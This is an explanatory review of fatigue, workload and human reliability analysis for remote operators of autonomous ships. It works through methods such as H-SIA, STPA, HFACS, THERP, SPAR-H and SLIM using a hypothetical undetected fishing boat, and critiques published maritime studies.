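*Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems* (Crestelo Moreno, Soto-López et al., 2023) followed 23 operators at two Spanish centres, Cartagena and Gijón, through 32 shifts. The operators rated their sleepiness on the seven-point Stanford scale before, during and after work. The average rose from 1.67 to 4.00 in the night shift, compared with 1.75 to 2.13 in the morning and 2.30 to 2.60 in the afternoon. Ratings of exertion also rose most at night, but the increase in mental demand did not differ significantly between shifts.

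The night shift lasted ten hours and the others seven, with no scheduled breaks, so the greater rise in sleepiness at night could reflect the time of day, the length of the shift, or both. Length alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because ten hours at the morning rate would have raised sleepiness by only about half a point, compared with the actual rise of 2.3. But fatigue may build faster towards the end of a long shift, and the sample included only six night shifts.

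Sleepiness and mental demand were correlated (r = 0.42), but this does not show that demanding work made the operators sleepy, because both may rise simply as a shift goes on. Operators who usually slept at least eight hours at home became 0.15 points sleepier during a shift, compared with 1.1 points for the others. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), although Crestelo Moreno and colleagues call sleep a protective factor.

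The operators also answered an alarm on a phone app about every 15 minutes. Their response times had no significant link to fatigue. In Gijón, which handled fewer than four ships a day, all but one participant responded more slowly after the shift than before it. Cartagena handled about 43 ships a day and showed no clear pattern. Its operators were often busy when the alarm sounded, so a slow response could mean they were tired or were talking to a ship.

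### How many ships can one operator supervise?

None of these three studies establishes how many ships one operator can safely supervise. The students had no ships to supervise, the mariners had one each, and the Spanish operators watched ships that other people were steering. MUNIN used six ships per operator as a planning figure.

The average workload is a poor guide to how often ships will need the operator at the same time. Suppose that each ship needs the operator's full attention for 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With two ships, both need attention together for 0.25 per cent of the time, or about 1 minute in an eight-hour watch. With six ships, at least two need attention together for 3.3 per cent of the time, or about 16 minutes, which is 13 times as long even though the average workload has only tripled.

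Yet for 74 per cent of the watch, none of the six ships needs full attention, so the same operator could be bored for most of the night and overloaded for a quarter of an hour. Real ships would probably need attention at the same time more often than this, since a storm or a failed satellite link can affect several at once. To study this problem, an experiment would have to vary both the number of ships and how often they get into trouble together, and last long enough for people to become bored.

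### From a watch roster to a missed turn

On 22 May 2025, the container ship NCL Salten ran aground in Norway and nearly hit a house. According to The Maritime Executive's *Police Arrest Second Officer Reporting He Was Asleep When Ship Grounded* (2025), the second officer was alone on the bridge and admitted he had fallen asleep. The ship had an alarm meant to sound when the officer on watch stops responding. The Maritime Executive reported a few days later that an official inspection had confirmed the alarm was off before the grounding.

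The reason the officer fell asleep is less certain. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Published reports* list had no report on the ship in July 2026. The inspection supports the link between the disabled alarm and the grounding, but does not establish that the watch roster or crew size made the officer tired.

Investigators attributed the grounding of the American tug Nathan E. Stewart in British Columbia in October 2016 to crew fatigue. The second mate had been working six hours on and six hours off for at least two days, according to gCaptain's *Crew fatigue caused 2016 grounding of Kirby tug Nathan E. Stewart*. The six hours off must also cover meals and washing, so nobody on this schedule gets a full night's sleep in one stretch. Shortly after one in the morning, the mate was alone and asleep in the wheelhouse, and the tug missed its next turn. It sank and released 29,000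 gallons (about 110,000 litres) of fuel.

Company rules required a second person on watch. WorkBoat's *Second mate fell asleep before Inside Passage grounding* reports that US investigators also thought an alarm requiring regular responses might have helped. Regulations did not require such an alarm.

A second person assigned to the watch does not help while elsewhere on the ship. The *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit, describes a chief officer who fell asleep after sending a seaman on a routine safety check, and the ship nearly ran aground. Lookouts also need a proper role in the watch. In *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse*, Davies (2026) reports that investigators blamed a collision that killed three fishers partly on lost sleep and partly on a "normalised" failure to integrate lookouts.

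Operators ashore can go home after work, so they don't need a six-on, six-off roster, but they still have to cover the night. The NTSB's *Deckhand Asleep at Helm Led to Dock Contact* quotes US investigators of another accident, who warn that moving from day to night shifts leads to more accidents and mistakes. Colleagues in a control room might notice that someone has fallen asleep, unless only one person is on duty at night. Staff ashore could also switch off an alertness alarm, just as they could on a ship.

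A ship that steers itself can make a planned turn while the operator sleeps, so the missed turn is the part of the accident most likely to disappear. The danger then comes when the operator has to take over. An alarm may wake the operator, but people often think slowly for several minutes after waking, and there may be less time than that to act. If the automation fails without raising an alarm, the operator sleeps on, and nobody is supervising the other ships on the same watch either.

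## Finding the errors an operator could make

An analyst has to specify an error before estimating the effect of fatigue, because fatigue raises the chance of some errors more than others. Suppose that when a ship's automation misses a boat ahead, rested operators watching from shore also overlook it in 5 of 100 encounters and tired ones in 15. Suppose also that operators who notice the boat fail to work the takeover control 1 time in 100, however tired they are. Fatigue then raises failed takeovers from about 6 in 100 to about 16. If an alarm alerted every operator to the boat, both groups would fail in only 1 of 100.

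Reliability analysts call a specified error of this kind a human failure event. *InSight-R* (2025), a framework for studying operators of digital control systems, treats it as the basic unit of human reliability analysis. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, describe performance-shaping factors as influencing the probability of such an event. Liu and Che (2026), in *Collision Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Considering Mental Workload*, link high workload to particular errors by remote operators, such as misreading information or skipping part of it while checking a manoeuvre the ship proposes.

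### An undetected fishing boat

Suppose that on the same midnight watch over three cargo ships, the detection software hasn't recognised the wooden fishing boat. The boat is approaching from the right, so the cargo ship has to give way, but the ship holds its course and no alarm sounds. The boat's lights are faintly visible in the camera picture, and the operator has six minutes to avoid a collision.

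Small vessels are a good place to start looking for errors. Bolbot (2022), in *A method to identify and rank objects and hazardous interactions*, ranked the objects an autonomous ship might meet by how often it would meet them and how serious a collision could be, and found that encounters with small vessels were the most critical. The method also identified objects missing from Automatic Identification System data, the radio broadcasts in which ships report their identity and position. An analyst who took scenarios only from those broadcasts might leave out fishing boats.

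### What can happen, in order

*Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (Ramos et al., 2019) introduced Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA), a method developed for ship collisions. Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2019) had already analysed the operator's tasks in avoiding a collision. H-SIA adds the ship's tasks, so analysts can trace a failure between operator and ship.

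The method begins with an event sequence diagram, a flowchart that starts with an initiating event and branches wherever the next event could turn out in more than one way. Analysts build it by answering set questions about the ship's design and degree of autonomy. For the fishing boat, the diagram would have these branches:

- The automation detects the boat and avoids it or, as here, holds its course.
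- An alarm sounds or, as here, it doesn't.
- The operator notices the boat or overlooks it. If the operator overlooks it, the vessels collide unless the fishing boat gets out of the way.
- The operator takes over adequately, inadequately or not at all. An inadequate takeover might come when the boat is already very close.
- The operator steers clear of the boat adequately, inadequately or not at all.

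Each route through the diagram leads to an outcome. Cheng and colleagues applied H-SIA to the autonomous ferry in their experiment and used three outcomes: collision, safety and near miss. They call it a near miss when the ferry avoids the collision but has a control problem that makes an accident on the next trip more likely.

The diagram is still not detailed enough for studying the operator's errors. An operator who "overlooks the boat" may have been watching another ship, or may have looked at the right picture without noticing the boat.

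### Dividing up the work

Analysts next use concurrent task analysis to work out which tasks must succeed for each event to go well. According to the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety*, task analysis dates from the 1960s and at first dealt mainly with human performance. The concurrent version also covers the machine, since a function in a computer program can count as a task. Analysts build one hierarchy of tasks for the operator and another for the ship, both with the same goal at the top. They turn the events from the diagram into high-level tasks and divide these into smaller ones.

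In H-SIA, analysts stop dividing a task when each basic task belongs to only one phase of the information-decision-action model and its links to the other agent's tasks are clear. Information means taking in and interpreting what is happening, decision means working out what to do, and action means doing it. The model comes from nuclear control rooms. A version called IDAC also represents how operators work as a crew, as Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues explain in *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations* (2024).

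An analyst has to divide "respond to the boat" further because it involves all three phases, but can stop at "press the takeover button" because it is only an action.

Analysts then find possible errors by stating how each basic task could go wrong. The table below adapts the tasks that Cheng and colleagues identified for the ferry and adds an example of a condition that might affect each error.

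| Basic task | Phase | Possible error | Condition that might affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the screens | Information | The operator doesn't check this ship regularly | Number of ships |
| Detect the boat | Information | The operator overlooks the lights or notices them late | Camera quality |
| Assess the collision risk | Decision | The operator expects the boat to pass clear | Experience |
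| Choose a manoeuvre | Decision | The operator picks a turn that brings the vessels closer | Available time |
| Take over | Action | The operator presses the button late or for the wrong ship | Layout of the controls |
| Steer | Action | The operator turns too little | Delay on the data link |

Fatigue could appear in the last column of several rows, with a different effect in each. The ferry list also includes noticing an alarm, which doesn't apply here because no alarm sounds.

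The ship's tasks include sending the camera picture ashore. This is an interface task, in which one agent passes data, a request or a command to another. The operator can't detect the boat unless this task succeeds. Suppose the designers have kept the screens uncluttered by showing only objects that the software has recognised. If the software hasn't recognised the boat, the operator could check the ship every minute and still not see it. An analyst who studied only the operator's tasks might record this as a failure to detect the boat and miss that the display caused it, which studying the ship's tasks as well would reveal.

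Correa-Jullian and colleagues, who work on automated cars, go further and look for machine counterparts to the factors that affect people. For example, they compare a person's fatigue or impairment with a computer short of memory or a sensor out of calibration. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025), also from outside shipping, describes a similar method. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes and look for possible failures wherever an arrow crosses between lanes.

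### How failures combine

Thieme (2020) calls concurrent task analysis "success-oriented" because analysts use it to describe what has to go right. *A generic approach to analysing failures in human* (2020) extended H-SIA with fault trees to describe what goes wrong. An analyst starts with an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. The cargo ship fails to avoid the fishing boat if its automation misses the boat and the operator also fails to intervene. Overlooking the boat, misjudging its course or taking over too late would each be enough for the operator to fail.

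Analysts can also use a fault tree to calculate probabilities, but they have to allow for failures with a common cause. Suppose the software misses 1 per cent of small boats and the operator overlooks 10 per cent. If these failures were independent, both would miss the boat in 1 of 1,000 encounters. But suppose 100 of the 1,000 encounters happen in fog. The software misses 9 boats in fog and 1 in the other 900 encounters, while the operator overlooks 55 per cent of boats in fog and 5 per cent otherwise. Their average miss rates are still 1 and 10 per cent, but both now miss the boat in 5 of 1,000 encounters.

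Liu and Che treat high workload as a common cause that can trigger several errors in the operator's tasks at once, so they don't treat misreading one item and skipping another as independent in their fault tree.

### Treating collisions as a control problem

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that accidents result from inadequate control as well as broken parts. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, which here include the deaths of the fishing crew and damage to either vessel.

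They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss under bad conditions. The relevant hazard is that the cargo ship comes too close to another vessel. Each hazard leads to a safety constraint, which here is that the ship must keep a minimum distance from other vessels.

The next step is a diagram of the control structure, which shows everyone and everything that gives commands and the feedback they receive. The operator sends commands through an interface to the automation, which controls the rudder and engine. Information from the sensors travels back the other way. *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions in Remotely Operated Maritime Autonomous Surface* (Hasbullah and Theotokatos, 2025) uses a chain like this one.

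Analysts then go through every command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is given, omitted, mistimed or applied for the wrong duration. For the takeover command, the four types could look like this:

| Type | Example with the fishing boat |
|---|---|
| Not given | The operator leaves the automation in control, and the ship holds its course towards the boat |
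| Given when unsafe | The operator takes over while the data link is too slow for manual steering |
| Mistimed or out of order | The operator takes over too late to turn, or starts steering before the automation has released control |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The operator hands back before the boat is clear, or steers this ship for so long that another goes unsupervised |

Pressing a button has no meaningful duration, so the last row concerns how long the operator stays in control. Handing control back too soon is particularly dangerous here because the automation still hasn't detected the boat, so it may return to its original course and steer towards the boat again. After the first turn works, the operator might reasonably assume that the danger has passed. Cheng and colleagues' event sequence diagram for the ferry ends with the operator's manoeuvre, so an analyst copying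 it would miss this error unless they added the handback.

### Why a command is unsafe or has no effect

In the last step, analysts find causal scenarios by asking why someone would give an unsafe command and why a safe command might not work. The operator may fail to take over because the boat isn't on the screen, the picture arrives late, or another ship needs attention. The operator may also press the button in time but have no effect because the data link has failed. Hasbullah and Theotokatos include a case in which restrictions in the interface prevent the operator from overriding the automation, a problem that more training wouldn't solve.

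Hasbullah and Theotokatos identify four losses and twelve hazards, and match safety constraints to six of the hazards. One countermeasure requires operators to confirm critical commands before the system executes them. This could prevent an operator from taking over the wrong ship, but it would also delay a takeover that was already late. A designer would have to check the confirmation step against all four types of unsafe control action before adding it.

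Their study is based on secondary data, which they acknowledge may limit its accuracy and practical relevance. They also aimed to combine STPA with model-based systems engineering, in which engineers keep a shared digital model of a system's parts, functions and connections. This would let them repeat the safety analysis as the design changed and after the ship entered service. So far they have completed only the STPA part and left the combination to future work.

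### Looking behind the operator

An STPA analyst can include managers and companies in the control structure, but many studies stop at the operator and the machine. In *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues added the levels of HFACS to STPA. They use STPA to identify an unsafe control action, then treat it as an unsafe act in HFACS and look for the preconditions, failures of supervision and organisational influences behind it.

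They illustrate this with an operator who gives a collision-avoidance command too late because too much information and a cluttered interface have weakened the operator's situation awareness. Poor simulator training and a failure to monitor workload contribute to these problems, and the company contributes to those failures by putting the volume of work ahead of control-centre design and fatigue management. The example is hypothetical, and a late command could have other causes. In the fishing boat case, for instance, the operator might be well trained and rested but have a screen that doesn't show the boat.

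Zhang and colleagues applied the framework to ships of IMO's degree two, which people control remotely with seafarers aboard. They consulted five experts: four academics and a former ship's officer who now also works in academia. The analysis produced:

- 5 types of accident and 5 hazards
- 10 control actions and 14 kinds of feedback
- 27 unsafe control actions, 13 involving the operator and 14 involving the ship's systems
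- 42 causal factors, 24 for the operator and 18 for the ship's systems

They trace the operator's unsafe control actions mainly to cognitive errors, to which workload, training or the organisation often contribute. They trace the unsafe control actions of the ship's systems mainly to technical failures. They also report that three factors contribute most often to the high-risk actions: the operator's poor physical or mental condition, unclear or unfair division of tasks, and physical failure or malicious damage affecting the interface.

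These three factors are worth investigating, but they aren't a measured ranking. Zhang and colleagues don't give the counts behind them or a method for deciding which actions are high-risk. Some labels also differ between the tables and the discussion. For example, the tables list the operator's poor condition separately from information overload, but the discussion calls the poor condition "mental overload".

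The HFACS levels also add less about organisations than the late-command example suggests. Only eight of the 42 factors come from this part of the analysis. Six are preconditions, and the other two are inadequate supervision and the division of tasks. The list leaves out the root cause in the example, which is the company's choice to put the volume of work first.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to an operator ashore. In the control structure, the operator receives commands from the remote operations centre, which suggests that the operator is aboard, but Zhang and colleagues elsewhere describe the operator as onshore. A seafarer aboard might see the fishing boat through a window even if the software and cameras missed it. But the seafarer and an operator ashore might each assume that the other was watching. Unclear division of tasks would then be a serious problem, which a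 ship with nobody aboard wouldn't have in this form.

### What each method finds and misses

H-SIA is better for following the fishing-boat encounter over time. The event sequence diagram distinguishes an operator who never notices the boat from one who notices it but turns too late, and the task analysis links both errors to what the ship does. H-SIA's main weakness is that analysts start from a particular event. If they begin with a boat on a collision course, they may never consider the handback or an unnecessary takeover in open water.

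STPA is better for finding commands that are dangerous even when everything works as designed, because analysts check each command against all four types. However, the list doesn't show how an accident would unfold, and it includes little about the operator's thinking unless the analyst adds a model of it. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes STPA-cog, which adds the IDAC model of operator thinking to STPA. HFACS adds supervision and company policy, but its categories don't show which command or piece of feedback went wrong.

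The length of an error list is a poor measure of its completeness. Cheng and colleagues identified seven operator errors for the ferry. They also cite a list of 22 errors from the 2019 task analysis by Ramos and colleagues and one of 190 from their own earlier system-theoretic study. The longest list has separate entries for perceiving other ships, perceiving the ship's technical condition and many other tasks. An analyst could lengthen the fishing-boat table in the same way, by listing a separate error for each screen, without identifying a new way a collision could happen.

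All these methods depend on what the analysts can imagine, and people who would use the system may notice other problems. *Human‑centred risk assessment for a land‑based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes a workshop whose participants worked through a handover in which an autonomous ferry requests help from an operator. They found that the project lacked procedures, an emergency plan and an "alarm philosophy", meaning principles for what should trigger an alarm and how urgent it should seem. Records of operators at work can also help. The *InSight-R* framework uses software to log what operators do during training and identifies both errors and unusually slow steps, which matter because a slow but correct takeover of the fishing boat could be as dangerous as a wrong one.

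Some researchers object to starting from human error. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* describes a shift in the field towards studying whole systems and reports doubts about the practical usefulness of error methods. For example, if the display hides the fishing boat, "operator fails to detect boat" is an accurate entry in a table of errors, but it draws attention to the operator, who is the person least able to fix the problem. Analysts still need to describe the operator's task to discover that the display makes it impossible, so the objection is a stronger argument against ending the analysis at the error than against listing the error.

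### STPA and probabilities

Critics of STPA point out that it gives no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework can't estimate how likely a failure is or how much risk it adds. A shipowner with money for either a better camera or a second operator could learn from STPA that both address real hazards, but not which would prevent more collisions.

Its defenders reply that calculations based on component failure rates can miss the most important problem, unsafe interactions between parts of a system, which Zhang and colleagues argue often cause accidents. Hasbullah and Theotokatos argue that the predefined checklists used in methods based on failure modes may not cover all the risks of a highly automated ship.

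The software might miss the fishing boat and still meet its specification, if the specification covers only vessels longer than 15 metres. The interface correctly shows everything the software has detected, and the operator follows the procedure and checks the screen. Nothing has failed, but the ship is about to hit the boat. Thomas (2020) notes in *Introduction to Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes* that reliability block diagrams, which are common in failure calculations, emphasise redundancy. Such a diagram could show the software and the operator as two independent safeguards, even though the operator sees only what the software has detected.

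This is a good argument against relying on component failure rates, but engineers can still estimate the probability of an interaction. They could send small boats past the ship in different conditions and count how often the software misses one and the operator's screen also fails to show it. The shipowner could use that figure when choosing between the camera and the second operator, who would be looking at the same screen.

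## Turning factor ratings into an error probability

To choose between a better camera and a second operator, the shipowner needs to know how often operators fail and how much each option would change that. Most methods of human reliability analysis start from a base probability, the chance of failing at a task in ordinary conditions, and adjust it for the actual conditions. If operators misjudge 1 in 100 crossing vessels on an ordinary watch, and a blurred camera picture makes misjudgement five times as likely, the adjusted estimate is 5 in 100. The methods differ in where the base probability comes from and in how they combine several factors.

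### THERP and its tables

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) dates from 1963, and Ramos and colleagues call it the first formal method of human reliability analysis. An analyst divides a task into steps and looks up the error probability for each step in a handbook written mainly for nuclear power stations. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) cite some of these probabilities. Picking the wrong display from several that look alike has a probability of 0.001. Failing to diagnose an abnormal event has a probability of 0.01 if the control room crew has 30 minutes and 0.1 if it has 20.

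The analyst then draws an event tree, which branches into success and failure at every step. Suppose an operator fails to perceive a fishing boat in 5 per cent of encounters, chooses a bad manoeuvre in 4 per cent of the remaining ones, and carries out a good manoeuvre wrongly in 1 per cent of the rest. The chance of succeeding at all three steps is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.90, so the operator fails in about 10 per cent of encounters.

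THERP takes considerable training and time. SPAR-H, which first appeared in 1995, is a simpler method derived from it.

### SPAR-H and its eight factors

Researchers at what is now Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It replaces THERP's long tables with two base error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that "diagnosis" covers all the thinking in a task, from interpreting information to deciding to act. "Action" covers carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button. Most tasks involve both, so the analyst calculates the two probabilities separately and adds them.

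The analyst rates eight factors and multiplies the base probability by the number for each rating:

| Factor | Multipliers for diagnosis | Differences for action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: failure certain; barely adequate: 10; nominal: 1; extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 | None |
| Stress | Extreme: 5; high: 2; nominal: 1 | None |
| Complexity | High: 5; moderate: 2; nominal: 1; obvious diagnosis: 0.1 | No "obvious" rating |
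| Experience and training | Low: 10; nominal: 1; high: 0.5 | Low: 3 |
| Procedures | Not available: 50; incomplete: 20; poor: 5; nominal: 1; diagnostic: 0.5 | No "diagnostic" rating |
| Ergonomics and interface | Missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10; nominal: 1; good: 0.5 | None |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: failure certain; degraded: 5; nominal: 1 | None |
| Work processes | Poor: 2; nominal: 1; good: 0.8 | Poor: 5; good: 0.5 |

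A "nominal" rating means ordinary conditions and leaves the error probability unchanged. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to choose it unless they have good evidence that a factor strongly affects the task. They define available time relative to the time the task requires, so six minutes could be more than enough for one decision but far too little for another.

### Four estimates for one fishing boat

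On the midnight watch, an alarm warns the operator that a ship can't find a safe way round a fishing boat, and the operator has to diagnose the collision risk. There is only about as much time left as the diagnosis takes, so the analyst rates the available time "barely adequate" (×10). The alarm was unexpected, so stress is "high" (×2). Other vessels nearby make the situation "moderately complex" (×2). The remaining factors are nominal.

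The plain product is 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 0.40. With a few more adverse factors, the product would pass 1, which is impossible for a probability. The 2005 SPAR-H manual therefore gives a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors:

HEP = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

Here N is the base probability and M is the product of the multipliers. With N = 0.01 and M = 40, the result is 0.40 / 1.39, or 0.29.

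The correction multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. A probability of 0.01 means 1 failure for every 99 successes. Multiplying the failures by 40 gives 40 failures for every 99 successes, which is 40 out of 139, or 0.29 again. The result stays below 1 however large the multiplier M becomes.

Whaley and colleagues apply the correction only when the plain product would exceed 1. Under their rule, the estimate for the fishing boat goes back to 0.40.

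Both rules can produce odd results. Barely adequate time and a poor interface multiply the base probability by 100, which makes failure certain. If the analyst adds high stress, M rises to 200, the correction applies and the probability falls to 0.67, so the extra stress appears to help the operator. Analysts could avoid this by always using the correction, which would give 0.50 without the stress and 0.67 with it.

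The analyst also has to ask whether the operator is stressed by anything other than the shortage of time. If not, counting both time and stress would count one cause twice, and Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to minimize the effect of time on the stress rating. Without the stress multiplier, the estimate is 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.20. Their guidance isn't entirely clear, though, because they also tell analysts to include the time pressure that operators feel in the stress rating.

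The same reasoning may remove complexity as a separate factor. If the other vessels matter only because the operator needs longer to assess them, the factor for short time already accounts for them and the estimate is 0.10. Analysts who fully agree about what is happening on the ship could therefore report 0.10, 0.20, 0.29 or 0.40.

Whaley and colleagues recommend first reserving enough time for the action and giving the rest to diagnosis, so the time for pressing the takeover button is nominal. If stress is also nominal, the action adds only 0.001, raising the total error probability from 0.20 to 0.201. On these figures, moving the button to a better place would make almost no difference, but an earlier alarm that gave the operator nominal time for diagnosis would cut the diagnosis estimate from 0.20 to 0.02.

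### Adding a second person

If two operators each misjudge the fishing boat with a probability of 0.20, and their errors are independent, both misjudge it in 4 of 100 encounters. But an operator who hears a colleague say "it'll pass clear" may accept that without checking. THERP and SPAR-H account for this with five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. At "high" dependence, the probability that the second person fails after the first has failed is (1 + N) / 2, where N is now the second person's failure probability when working independently. With N = 0.20, this is 0.60, so both fail in 12 of 100 encounters.

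Whaley and colleagues attribute dependence between larger tasks to a shared mistaken picture of the situation, which new information can correct. They consider dependence likely when a checker knows and trusts the operator and checks without a form. A second operator ashore may therefore help more by looking at the radar separately than by looking over a colleague's shoulder.

### Where the multipliers come from

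Boring and Blackman trace many of the multipliers to THERP. The values for complexity, for example, come from its probabilities of responding wrongly to several alarms at once: 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six. SPAR-H's developers made three alarms the nominal case, four "moderately complex" and six "highly complex". An analyst who doubles the error probability for a busy crossing therefore assumes that extra ships affect an operator much as a fourth alarm affects a nuclear crew.

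The multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading information has an even less obvious source, THERP's probability for a control that works contrary to what most people expect. If a fishing boat doesn't appear on the operator's screens at all and everything else is nominal, the error probability is 0.01 × 50 = 0.50, which would mean that half of all operators correctly diagnose the risk from a boat they cannot see. An analyst should set this probability to 1, or treat the missing boat as an equipment failure.

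Where THERP had no suitable figures, the developers used other methods or their own judgement. Most of the multipliers that lower the error probability for good conditions are based on judgement. Some values also changed considerably between the 1995 and 2005 versions. The multiplier for a missing procedure rose from 10 to 50, while the multiplier for poor crew dynamics, which the developers renamed and broadened to "work processes", fell from 10 to 2 for diagnosis.

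### SLIM and BORA: weights instead of fixed multipliers

The Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM), published in 1984, also began in the nuclear industry, but analysts can choose their own factors. Experts rate how favourable each factor is for a task, for example from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and weight each factor by its importance, with the weights adding up to 1. The success likelihood index (SLI) is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight.

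An index of 5 isn't yet a probability. The analyst converts it with this equation:

log HEP = a × SLI + b

To find a and b, the analyst needs two tasks whose error probabilities are known. Suppose one has an index of 3 and a probability of 0.1, and the other has an index of 7 and a probability of 0.001. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −1 and −3, so a is −0.5 and b is 0.5. For a new task with an index of 5, the logarithm is then −2 and the probability is 0.01.

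The estimate depends on the error probabilities assumed for the two known tasks. If the better task actually has a probability of 0.01, a and b both become −0.25, and the estimate for the new task triples to 0.032, even though the experts' ratings haven't changed.

The Norwegian BORA project, which studied oil and gas leaks offshore, used a different formula. Its analysts multiply an industry-average probability by a weighted sum of scores for the risk-influencing factors:

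P = P(average) × (w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + …)

Each w is a weight and each Q is a score. An average factor scores 1. The scores for the best and worst conditions come from the lowest and highest probabilities that experts consider realistic. For a task with an average probability of 0.02 and a highest value of 0.10, the worst score is 0.10 / 0.02 = 5. If the interface has a weight of 0.5 and is in the worst condition, while all other factors are average, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, and the estimated error probability is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06.

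The BORA estimate is 0.10 when every factor is at its worst, so it can't exceed 1, as a SPAR-H product can. But the formula can understate one overwhelming problem. If fatigue has a weight of 0.2 and the operator is asleep, the sum is only 1.8 and the estimate is 0.036. In SPAR-H, an analyst would rate the operator "unfit" and treat failure as certain.

### Two applications to autonomous ships

*Prediction Model of Human Error Probability in Autonomous Cargo Ships* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses THERP to study emergencies on a remotely controlled ship with no seafarers aboard (IMO's degree three). This is a different team from the one that combined STPA with HFACS. They drew an event tree of the operator's response and built a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, for its perception, decision and execution stages. The journal version is *A probabilistic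 model of human error assessment for autonomous cargo ships* (2020).

The team used THERP's structure and asked experts for the numbers, both for the underlying factors and for how these affect each stage. They then calculated an error probability for each stage and tested how much it changed with each factor. This can show which factor matters most within the model, but if the experts overestimated the effect of stress, the model would rank stress too highly.

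Liu, Aydin and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of human-machine interface (HMI) operational errors for maritime autonomous surface ships*, used SLIM for the same degree of autonomy. They identified six factors by consulting 16 experts: six ship's masters, three chief officers, three safety inspectors and four academics. Five experts (three masters and two academics) then rated these factors for 21 tasks, from checks before departure to docking.

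The experts rated each factor's importance in words such as "medium high". Liu and colleagues converted these ratings into numbers using fuzzy sets, which represent a vague term as a range of values. "Medium high", for example, runs from 0.5 to 0.9, with 0.7 as the best fit. The resulting weights were 0.20 for fatigue, 0.18 each for complexity and training, 0.17 for communication, 0.16 for environmental factors and 0.10 for stress.

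These weights don't match the answers printed in the paper. The paper shows two of the five experts rating fatigue's importance "very low", which would move fatigue from first place to fifth. The published weight for fatigue fits if "very low" is a misprint for "very high", but the figures for some other factors need a different explanation.

Liu and colleagues compared their results with those from CREAM, a method that estimates errors from general working conditions. The table shows seven of the 21 tasks.

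| Task | Error probability, SLIM | Error probability, CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Set the route and update the system | 0.171 | 0.286 |
| Avoid collisions by ordering course and engine changes | 0.149 | 0.162 |
| Report arrival time and need for tugs | 0.111 | 0.082 |
| Set the autopilot and keep watch | 0.0094 | 0.0002 |
| Monitor the ship and deal with alerts | 0.0037 | 0.00002 |
| Intervene when the ship detects a risk | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
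| Dock the ship | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |

They blame complexity, stress and fatigue for errors in setting the route, and insufficient practical training and poor communication for errors in collision avoidance.

The docking result implies one error in about 46,000 attempts, which is hard to believe for a task that requires precise control close to a quay. The experts gave docking the same complexity rating as checking the communication link, 7 on a scale where 9 is the most favourable. Whaley and colleagues expect most error probabilities in an emergency to lie between 0.1 and 0.0001, and suggest never going below 0.00001 for a single error. They point out that an error probability of one in a million is about the same as a middle-aged operator's chance of having a fatal heart attack within the hour.

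The conversion from index to probability explains the wide spread in the probabilities. The 21 indices lie between 3.93 and 5.88 on a nine-point scale, but the highest probability is nearly 8,000 times the lowest. The published figures imply that a is about −2, so a one-point drop in the index multiplies the probability by 100. If the experts had rated fatigue one point worse for a task, the index would have fallen by 0.2 and the error probability would have been two and a half times as high.

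Liu and colleagues set the constants a and b from the highest and lowest indices. They don't name two tasks with measured error rates, which SLIM needs for calibration. The ranking of the tasks is therefore more useful than the probabilities, because it depends only on the ratings and weights.

They describe the SLIM and CREAM results as almost similar and conclude that CREAM verifies their approach. The three highest probabilities agree to within a factor of two, but six of the 21 differ by more than a factor of ten. The two estimates for dealing with alerts differ by a factor of 170, which is important because alerts are central to a remote operator's job. Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence for their approach, since both sets of numbers come from expert judgement, not observed errors.

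Simulator trials could test some of these probabilities. If operators set the route wrongly 17 per cent of the time, 30 trials should produce about five errors. Assuming independence, the 21 probabilities imply that an operator makes at least one error on 47 per cent of voyages. Testing the docking figure would take far more trials than any simulator centre could run.

*A hybrid human reliability analysis approach* applies CREAM to the same kind of operator and uses a Bayesian network to estimate how much control the operator has over the work. This method, too, has a way of handling subjective judgement, which can show uncertainty but can't replace missing data.

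### Do nuclear error rates apply to ships?

Ramos and colleagues warn that operators' work in a nuclear control room doesn't always resemble work in other industries. For example, SPAR-H's base probability for diagnosis assumes about 30 minutes, and its definition of "extra time" requires more than 30 minutes. A remote operator with six minutes to avoid a boat could therefore never be rated as having extra time, even if the diagnosis took only one minute. Whaley and colleagues suggest comparing the spare time with the time required instead of applying the limit too literally, an approach that suits ships better.

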